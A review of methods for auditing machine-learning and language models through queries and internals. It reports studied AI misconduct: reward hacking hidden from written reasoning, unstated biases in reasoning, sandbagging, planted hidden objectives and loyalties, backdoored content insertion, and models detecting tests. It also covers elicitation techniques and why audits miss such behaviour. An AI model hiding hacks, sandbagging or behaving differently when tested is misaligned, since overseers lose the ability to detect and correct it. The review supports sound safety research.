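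Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use realistic pictures instead of noise. A language model writes a description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the audited classifier returns the probability of a chosen category. The language model then revises the description to raise that probability. If the descriptions for a type of water bird drift towards lakes and reeds, the classifier may be relying on the background. Carnemolla and colleagues report results competitive with those of methods that use the weights, and say that their method gives insight into a model's "internal reasoning". The claim about internal reasoning is too strong, because the search finds inputs that produce a high output, and two classifiers with different mechanisms could respond to those inputs in the same way. The search is also limited to what the language model describes and the generator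 can draw.

### Varying irrelevant words

An auditor can perturb text by replacing one piece with another, since a word can't be adjusted slightly the way an image's brightness can. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put irrelevant material before a fixed question and varied the material at random. In one setting, they put a list of ten animals before a question about whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7. In other settings, they varied the paraphrase of each sentence in a story, its typing errors, or the values in a block of technical data. They also asked whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model was conscious.

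Four kinds of material and three questions made 12 settings. Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran them on 16 open models with written reasoning switched off, using 12,000 random prompts per setting for each model. They then fitted the formula

log-odds = b + w₁(s₁) + w₂(s₂) + … + w_L(s_L)

Here s₁ is the fragment in the first slot, w₁(s₁) is its weight there, L is the number of slots and b is a constant. This is a linear-nonlinear model like the ones psychophysicists use, and the weights are its template. The technical data had 12 slots with six possible values each, so the model used 72 weights and a constant to describe about 2.2 billion possible prompts.

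To test the fit, Boix-Adsera and Tessler predicted the log-odds for prompts they hadn't used to estimate the weights. R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain, ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.99 across models and settings, with a median of about 0.75. At 0.75, the typical error is half as large as the typical variation between prompts. At 0.3, it is 84% as large, so the weights are of little use for predicting any single answer.

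The researchers read the log-odds directly from the logits, so their measurements had no sampling noise. An auditor who saw only one randomly drawn answer per prompt would need many more prompts to estimate the weights as precisely, roughly 16 times as many if the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and the weights explain 75% of that variance.

These results show that irrelevant wording can change a model's answer, and that many small effects can add up to a large one. The fitted weights also predicted log-odds far outside the range of the random prompts, and effects found in one model often had the same direction in others. An auditor comparing two loan applications that are meant to differ only in postcode could mistake the effect of an incidental difference in wording for an effect of the postcode.

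### Why a good additive fit doesn't show an additive mechanism

A formula that adds up separate effects can fit well even when there are none. Suppose a model's log-odds rise by 1 when two particular fragments are both in the prompt, and neither fragment does anything alone. If each fragment appears in half of the prompts, independently of the other, the best additive formula gives each a weight of 0.5:

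| Fragments in the prompt | Actual change in log-odds | Change predicted by the additive formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The formula's R² is 0.67, not far below the median that Boix-Adsera and Tessler found. If each fragment appears in 90% of the prompts, R² rises to 0.95, because the prompts that would expose the error are then rare. An auditor who suspects a particular pair can test all four combinations in equal numbers, but there are far more pairs to test than fragments.

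Even a perfect fit would not show how the models compute their outputs, because programs that work differently can give identical outputs, as the two programs for modular addition do. The language models in the experiment pass each prompt through many nonlinear layers, and the fitted sum describes only the layers' combined result.

A fit may also hold only for the kind of perturbation that produced it. Neri's observers looked linear in each kind of noise, but no single linear model explained all their behaviour. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that the effects stayed additive when they changed the surrounding prompt. This makes their formula more useful for prediction, but it still covers only a few kinds of irrelevant text and three two-way questions.

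### How the wording of a test affects its result

Other parts of a prompt combine less neatly. Researchers often tell a language model to play a particular person and then give it a personality questionnaire. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers depended on the person described and how much on incidental features of the prompt. They used five personas and wrote five equivalent versions of each of four other components: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. This gave 625 versions of every item for each persona.

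The team tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On a standard personality inventory, answers to two equivalent prompts differed on average by about half a point to one point on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols moved the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For many items, these four incidental components together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. The problem was smaller in larger models, but it persisted for some items even at 14 billion parameters.

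No single component explained much of the remaining variation, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to interactions. For example, letters might produce more agreement than numbers under one instruction and less under another. The additive formula that worked for lists of animals would miss effects like this.

The results may not hold for the best current models, which are much larger. The personas may also have included too little information about the traits that the questionnaires measure, which would make incidental effects look large by comparison. The team inferred the answers from the probabilities of the option symbols, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely.

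The interactions are the more serious problem for an auditor. Suppose the auditor compares loan applications from two postcodes under the same instruction. If the instruction adds a constant to the log-odds, it affects both applications equally and cancels out. But if it interacts with the postcode, the auditor may find a penalty under one instruction and none under another. The auditor can address this by repeating the comparison with several instructions and formats, including the ones the lender uses.

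### Perturbing a model's stated reasons

An auditor can also ask the model what it based a decision on. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for checking such explanations. The model classifies a text, such as a film review, and reports a probability, a list of factors and a weight for each factor. The researchers change the weights at random, send them back with the same text, and ask for a new probability. After many repetitions, they fit a linear surrogate that predicts the probability from the weights.

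LAMP's surrogates explained on average between 16% and 42% of the variance across four commercial models and three tasks. The researchers also rewrote the texts to strengthen or weaken particular factors. The surrogates predicted the new probabilities better than a constant guess, and generally better than LIME, a popular method that hides words in the input and fits a linear surrogate to the results. This comparison favoured LAMP somewhat, because the rewritten texts varied the factors that LAMP had extracted.

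Chen and colleagues warn against using the surrogate to explain underlying mechanisms. The warning is especially important here because the method changes the model's explanation of its decision, which may have little to do with what caused the decision. If a prompt tells the model that the acting should count for more, the model can work out a suitable probability regardless of how it reached the first one, since it writes the probability as part of its answer. A good fit therefore shows that the model's explanations and reported probabilities are consistent with each other, but an invented explanation could also be consistent with those probabilities.

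### Hint tests

Hint tests compare a model's written reasoning with a cause of its answer that the auditor controls. The auditor asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the auditor checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the idea to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues such as a suggested answer could change a model's choice without appearing in its explanation. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

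Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the answer suggested by a written hint in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as classified by Claude Sonnet 4. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and did not clearly rise with model size.

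Young also had the same replies judged a second way, by a keyword search followed by a vote of three other language models on unclear cases. The two methods sometimes disagreed widely:

| What the hint said | Cases where the answer switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
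| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| This answer is in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The search counted any reply with a phrase that referred to the hint, such as a mention of what the professor believed. The stricter test used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model explain the difference. An acknowledgement rate depends on the test as well as the model.

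Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hints. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer. When Young only reordered the options, 186 of 5,976 answers moved to the target. If a similar number would have moved without a hint, those answers would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row of the table. Reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be accurate in those cases. An auditor could estimate how often this happens by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint.

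The result also depends on which text the auditor can read. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one option, so they may just have been answering briefly. Either way, an auditor whose API doesn't return the raw reasoning could badly underestimate how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

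### Factors that the reasoning leaves out

In a hint test, the auditor has to choose the hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for factors that influence more realistic decisions. The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. A language model read 30 sample applications, suggested factors that might matter, and wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers then compared the tested models' decisions.

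They reported a factor if it met two conditions. It had to change decisions more often in one direction than the other, by more than chance could explain, and the reasoning had to cite it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions. Religion met both conditions in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, a sentence giving the applicant a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the rejected version and acceptable in the approved one.

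In the hiring task, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black people, by about three to five percentage points. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish. The researchers call any systematic effect like this "bias" and leave open whether it is unfair. Speaking Spanish could be a good reason to interview someone for some jobs.

The statistics support a claim about the average effect but usually not about a particular applicant. Suppose that adding the sentence about religion turned 220 rejections into approvals and 128 approvals into rejections. The difference of 92 is 3.7% of 2,500. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the difference would have a standard deviation of √348, or about 19, so a difference of 92 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But many of the 348 changes could be random reactions to an extra sentence, and the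 auditor can't tell which ones. This also affects the 12.4% figure, because the reasoning shouldn't be expected to cite religion when religion wasn't the cause.

### What these tests prove about causes

A controlled change to the input gives strong evidence about what causes a model's decisions, even if the auditor knows nothing about the model's internals. If two versions of an input differ in only one factor, and enough pairs show a consistent difference in decisions, that factor must have caused the difference. The main risk is that the versions also differ in some other way. For example, a first name chosen to signal a different gender may also suggest a different age or social class. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to filter out changes with side effects like these, but acknowledge that the filter has limits.

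The test doesn't show how the factor affected the decision. The sentence about religion might have influenced the decision before the model wrote any reasoning, and the text might then have justified a conclusion already reached. Or it might have changed how the model weighed the applicant's debts as it wrote. Both routes could give the same decisions and the same text. The reasoning also doesn't prove that the model deliberately concealed a factor it left out, or that it used a factor it mentioned in the way it described. Arcuschin and colleagues treat the reasoning as one more output to monitor, not as a record of the model's computations.

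Researchers can learn more by perturbing the reasoning itself. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If corrupting part of the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that part. The results varied considerably by task. An auditor can't run these tests through an API that hides the reasoning and doesn't allow edits to it.

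Written reasoning may be more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it, because the model then has to write out some of the necessary steps. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this argument but point out that the text may still omit things that influence the answer. For example, a model could need to write out arithmetic to calculate whether an applicant can afford a loan, and still be influenced by the applicant's religion without mentioning it.

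Training can also change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

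If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 800. An auditor who counted only those would have reported that hacking fell by about 10%.

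## Can queries alone find planted flaws and hidden objectives?

When researchers audit a commercial model, nobody has a complete list of its flaws. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, couldn't check the biases they found in loan and hiring decisions against one. Researchers can get round this by planting a flaw in a model and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what they did. They can then check the auditor's report against the flaw they planted.

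A test of an auditor needs healthy models as well as flawed ones, to show how often the auditor raises a false alarm. Otherwise, an auditor who calls every model flawed would get a perfect score. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy planning. They also insist on testing every claim an auditor makes against the model.

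The planted flaw also has to show in the model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports testing this on 13 models from AuditBench, a public collection of models with hidden behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts chosen to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not be at fault.

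### A blinded test on stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model can audit other models using only queries. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The audited models predicted either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months, from 25 facts recorded when the patient entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness.

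For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), an explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs) and a neural network. All eight models had an AUROC of about 0.79, which means a patient who had the outcome got a higher score than one who didn't about 79% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

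Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

| Flaw | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Lowers the log-odds by 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their field of vision (hemianopia) |
| Reversed risk factor | Makes a factor lower the predicted risk by as much as it used to raise it | Drowsiness |
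| Implausible step | Raises or lowers the log-odds by 1 above some cut-off | Age above 69 |

These are large errors. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It was given the type of model it was auditing and the meaning of each input, along with a calculator that ran short programs. These programs could send the audited model a batch of invented patients and get back the exact log-odds for each. The calculator gave no access to weights, training data or patient records. The prompt was identical for clean and flawed copies and didn't mention planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, typically in 16 minutes and with 12 calls to the calculator.

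Liu and Yang set the marking rules before the first run and used a program to apply them. They also searched the calls for attempts to look inside the calculator instead of querying the model, and found none in the query-only runs.

Exact log-odds make this kind of search efficient. Suppose an auditor suspects that the model underestimates the risk for women with hemianopia. The auditor invents one patient and asks for four versions of them:

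| | No hemianopia | Hemianopia |
|---|---|---|
| Man | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Woman | −1.4 | −1.9 |

Hemianopia adds 0.5 to the man's log-odds but subtracts 0.5 from the woman's, so her log-odds with hemianopia are 1 lower than the separate effects of sex and hemianopia imply. Twenty-five inputs form only 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, so if each input had two values, a program could check every pair and triple for one invented patient with about 20,000 queries.

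### What GPT-6 Astra found

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, which flipped the effect of a visuospatial disorder that raised the log-odds of death by 0.29 in the clean model. The other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75.

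GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, a formula made of straight lines, lines with a bend, and products of two inputs. On patients from later in the trial, the surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for simpler formulas of the kind an analyst might fit. GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms and the simpler formulas had 42, so GPT-6 Astra's are useful for prediction but too long for a clinician to understand. The surrogates were least accurate for the neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941.

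A high R² doesn't guarantee that a surrogate includes the flaw. Suppose a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across patients, and a formula reproduces them perfectly except for omitting a shift of 1 in a subgroup containing 6% of the patients. Its R² would still be about 0.975. The search for specific problems is therefore much better evidence that GPT-6 Astra could find flaws than the accuracy of its surrogates.

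### The reports that failed the check

The 96 runs reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model, and 655 of those (60%) failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail.

The check looked at the model's average behaviour. A reported step or subgroup passed only if the departure was at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a reported reversal passed only if the factor lowered the predicted risk on average. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures into three groups:

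| What the model did | Reports | Share of all checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| It behaved as reported on average, but by less than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| It behaved as reported for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| It did not behave as reported in either of these ways | 164 | 15% |

All but three of the 412 were small steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions naturally change in steps. The median step was 0.15, enough to raise a risk of 50% to 54%, and one in eight was below 0.05. GPT-6 Astra had described these models correctly, but most clinicians would not call such steps problems. The 60% figure therefore overstates how often GPT-6 Astra was wrong about the models, but not how much sorting a hospital would have to do.

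The order of the list helped only when there was a flaw to find. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But GPT-6 Astra reported more problems on clean models than on flawed ones, 17.3 per run against 10.0, and 21 of the 24 runs on clean models listed at least one. The top problem on those 21 lists passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 the model did not show the problem at all. A hospital that doesn't know whether its model is flawed therefore can't rely on the top item, but it can have a program test each claim with further queries, as Liu and Yang recommend.

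A correct description of a model may still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for pairs of inputs chosen at random. After Liu and Yang discarded relationships that the training data didn't support, 33% of the rest held, about the same as the 30% from an ordinary statistical scan. Much of what the models had learned beyond the well-known risk factors was noise, so an auditor that describes the models accurately will report that noise too.

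### Why a purpose-written script did as well

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to do the audit. Using only queries, it found all 24 flaws, and every report it made passed the check.

The comparison favours the script. Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors for stroke. The script also used the same measures as the check, with thresholds at least as strict, so its reports were almost certain to pass. GPT-6 Astra had to design its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge to recognise a reversed factor.

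But GPT-6 Astra also had help from its prompt, which defined a problem as an effect in the wrong direction, a group whose predicted risk differs from what their other inputs imply, or an abrupt step. Liu and Yang had planted exactly these kinds of flaw. A model that gave higher risks to patients of even age than to those of odd age would fit none of these descriptions well, and an auditor working through them might miss it. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they didn't test what a language model finds when it isn't told what kind of flaw to look for, which is where it would need to outperform a script.

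### How little the weights added

GPT-6 Astra repeated the audit of the two clean neural networks with the weights loaded into the calculator. The surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them, so the weights barely improved the description. Because neither network contained a planted flaw, the comparison doesn't show whether the weights would have helped to find one.

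An earlier experiment partly fills that gap. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. With a calculator, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, including 12 runs in which it could only query the network. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship.

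Liu and Yang trained another network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated their risk. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a version trained on complete records, and it had the weights in that run.

The weights were much less useful without a calculator. When GPT-6 Astra had to read the numbers in its prompt, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights but in only 4 of 6 runs on networks of 3,457 weights. It often wrote that it couldn't do the calculation it had planned, and used an approximation around one typical patient instead.

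In the radiotherapy test by Nusrat and Nusrat, by contrast, reading weights worked better than querying, but the query-only auditor had no calculator and a limited number of requests. Liu and Yang suggest that the budget for computation and queries explains the difference. This is plausible because each of their planted flaws is part of the function the network computes. The result doesn't extend to claims about mechanism, and Liu and Yang warn that it may not extend to larger or less regular models.

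### Hidden objectives and secrets in language models

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a language model that the model doesn't disclose when asked, and people or other language models try to identify it. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams different levels of access to a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the objective, which was to exploit the system that scored the model during training. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

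*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared auditing methods on three types of model, each with a different kind of secret. The auditor was a smaller language model.

The study's most successful black-box methods were prefilling and user persona sampling. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The white-box methods included the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the computation into word predictions, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into patterns that researchers can label.

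The table shows how the methods performed when someone asked the model directly for its secret.

| Secret | What the auditor knew beforehand | Best black-box methods | White-box methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word the model gives hints about | There is a secret word | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | The model follows an encoded instruction | Over 90% success | Better than reading the reply alone, but worse than the best black-box methods |
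| Whether the user is male or female | The model knows the user's gender | Over 90% success | Better than reading the reply alone, but worse than the best black-box methods |

Black-box methods worked notably better on the secret word when the auditor also asked for it in another language. In the last row, the auditor had only two options, so guessing would be right half the time.

Cywiński and colleagues convincingly explain the weaker white-box results. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activations may then not contain the secret. When the model answered ordinary questions to which the secret was relevant, white-box tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools gave almost no help on the original models, which had no secret, so the clues came from what the researchers had planted.

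The black-box methods in this experiment need access that some APIs don't provide. An auditor who can send only complete messages can't start the model's reply or make it write the user's side of the conversation. The auditors also saw only one exchange at a time, so the experiment didn't test how well long conversations would work.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested longer investigations on a wider range of behaviours. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, support for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and invented citations on AI safety. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how they acquired it and how strongly they resist questioning.

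The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each audit 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or plain text completion | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
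| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Conversations recorded by another auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | White-box | 22.3% |

The methods that had worked best for Cywiński and colleagues made no difference when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to use them on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, Haiku never used it. When a second model wrote the prompts, the same methods performed best in the test.

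White-box tools helped with some models. The success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with a white-box tool for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and resisted questioning less strongly. For the models that resisted more strongly, white-box tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on average. No tool, black-box or white-box, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group.

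Claude Haiku 4.5, the auditor, often had relevant evidence but did not reach the right conclusion, and in two cases better access would not have prevented the mistake. In the first, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code. In the second, a model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The recorded conversations described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

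In other cases the tool showed the auditor what to test for. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely thought of this possibility in ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model was made to write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the two less resistant versions.

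The auditor knows that every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show what the auditor would report about a model without one.

### Games with healthy models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. They gave five models to a team of three or four people. Two of the models underperformed on some tests. The other three did not, but they had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

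In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three healthy models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. The team had access to activations as well as replies. Taylor and colleagues blame the result mainly on the team's reliance on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, because the models' odd habits looked suspicious. A detector based on activations correctly identified one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

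Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested an automated method on many more models. Someone had tampered with 216 language models so that they inserted particular content, such as the name of a country, when they did one kind of task, such as writing a verse. The auditor can query both the suspect model and the original model that it came from, and works in two steps:

1. For each of 141 kinds of task, compare the probabilities that the two models give to the next token, and keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
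2. Collect 90 replies from each model on each of those tasks, and look for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's replies and none of the original's.

The method identified the right task for 117 of the 216 models and flagged one of 30 clean models. It works best when the planted behaviour is frequent. Of the 108 models based on Meta's Llama, 53 inserted the content in at least 60% of their replies. The method identified the task for 45 of those 53, but for only 11 of the other 55.

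Checking more tasks made the results worse. When Sun and colleagues applied the second step to all 141 tasks, they identified the right one for only 16 of the 108 Llama models and flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Ordinary training also gives a model favourite phrases, such as "make sure", and a wider search finds more of them. GPT-6 Astra produced long lists of small steps in the stroke models for a similar reason, since a thorough search of any complicated model will find irregularities.

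Sun and colleagues' method needs log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. They call it black-box, but needing log-probabilities makes it grey-box by Casper and colleagues' definition.

### When the model's own explanation helps

*Pando* (Zhong and Muhamed, 2026) suggests why white-box tools help in some audits and not in others. It used 720 models that made decisions by a hidden rule. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict new ones. If the model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. If it gave no explanation or a false one, a white-box method that measures how strongly each part of the input affects the output raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

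*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a similar pattern in 163 models that answered medical questions with a planted bias about race, gender or age. Query-only audits were more successful when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). All three white-box tools improved audits of the racial bias, but one made audits of the age bias slightly worse.

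White-box tools add little in a test where the model's reasoning reveals the answer. AuditBench and the stroke models therefore can't show whether queries are enough in general. That depends partly on how much the model reveals in words, and an auditor usually can't tell whether those words are true.

### What the auditors knew beforehand

The auditors in these experiments also started with very different information.

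| Experiment | What the auditor knew | What the auditor still had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke models (Liu and Yang) | Every input, and the kinds of problem to look for | Whether there was a problem, and where |
| Secrets (Cywiński and colleagues) | The kind of secret | The secret itself |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | The model has a hidden behaviour | What the behaviour is |
| Sandbagging (Taylor and colleagues) | Some of the five models may underperform | Which models, and on which tests |
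| Inserted content (Sun and colleagues) | The original model, and a list of tasks that includes the right one | Whether there is tampering, which task, and what content |
| Medical biases (Wang and colleagues) | Ten answers in which the bias is present | What the bias is |

Auditors tended to do best when they had the least left to work out, but the experiments also differ in models, tools and scoring, so the table can't show how much prior information mattered. Comparisons within one experiment are better evidence. When Sun and colleagues removed the correct task from the auditor's list of 141 but kept the models and access the same, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

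Sun and colleagues also tried activations instead of log-probabilities in the first step. With only the original model for comparison, log-probabilities put the right task in the top three for 73 of the 108 models, while activations did so for 25 or 29, depending on the kind of activation. When the auditor also had clean models trained on the same tasks, activations put the right task in the top three for all 108. In this experiment, having clean models for comparison helped far more than having access to the suspect model's activations. But even with the right task, the second step detected only 64 of the 108.

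*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that query-only audits detected narrow hidden loyalties only when the auditor knew whom the loyalty favoured, and usually missed them even then.

An outside auditor of a deployed model rarely has anyone to confirm that there is a flaw, say what kind it is, or supply ten examples of it. Success in a planted-flaw test is therefore best read as an estimate of what auditors can do once they know roughly where to look from a complaint, a leak or a document.

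### Why free text is harder than 25 numbers

GPT-6 Astra had a complete list of the inputs that could affect a stroke model's prediction. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no facts, which can combine in about two million ways, and the others are age, blood pressure, hours since the stroke and the number of symptoms that doctors couldn't assess. A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms. Most of them are nonsense, but nobody has a list of the features that matter in the rest. To find the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, an auditor had to think of varying the user's employer.

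The auditor of a stroke model can also change one input and hold the other 24 fixed, which is rarely possible with text. Changing one thing at a time is even harder in a conversation, because each reply depends on everything before it. The model that grew more enthusiastic over time would look normal to an auditor who sent only single messages.

The flaws in the stroke models also affected large groups of patients. Each planted subgroup contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so a random sample of 50 would include at least one patient from the subgroup about 95% of the time. But a language model may misbehave only in response to a phrase that hardly anyone uses, and after n clean replies to random prompts, its failure rate could still be about 3/n.

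Every query to a stroke model returned one exact number, so the program could compare results without judgement. But a language model returns text, and someone has to decide whether a reply is flattering, evasive or biased, which two auditors may disagree about.

Finally, a language model, unlike a stroke model, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models distinguished records of evaluations from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

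## How much do logits, activations, data and computing power add?

An auditor who misses a flaw through an API might find it with access to the model's activations or with ten times as many queries. Experiments that compare kinds of access usually keep the auditor's other resources fixed, so they can't show which would help more. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) jointly varied access to the model, the number of queries, and the computing power available to analyse the replies.

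### Exchange rates between resources

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a detector, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They trained it on examples with known answers, gave it only the information available at a certain level of access, and scored it on new examples. At the lowest level, the detector saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the logit or log-probabilities, and further levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured computing power by the detector's size, meaning its number of parameters. They ran every combination of access, queries and detector size 64 times.

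They then drew contour lines through the combinations that gave the same score. Suppose a detector does equally well with 100 replies and their activations or with 1,000 replies and their log-probabilities. At that level of accuracy, a company that won't share activations could offer ten times as many queries instead. But if no number of queries gives the same score, the auditor needs access to the activations.

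### Estimating a fairness gap

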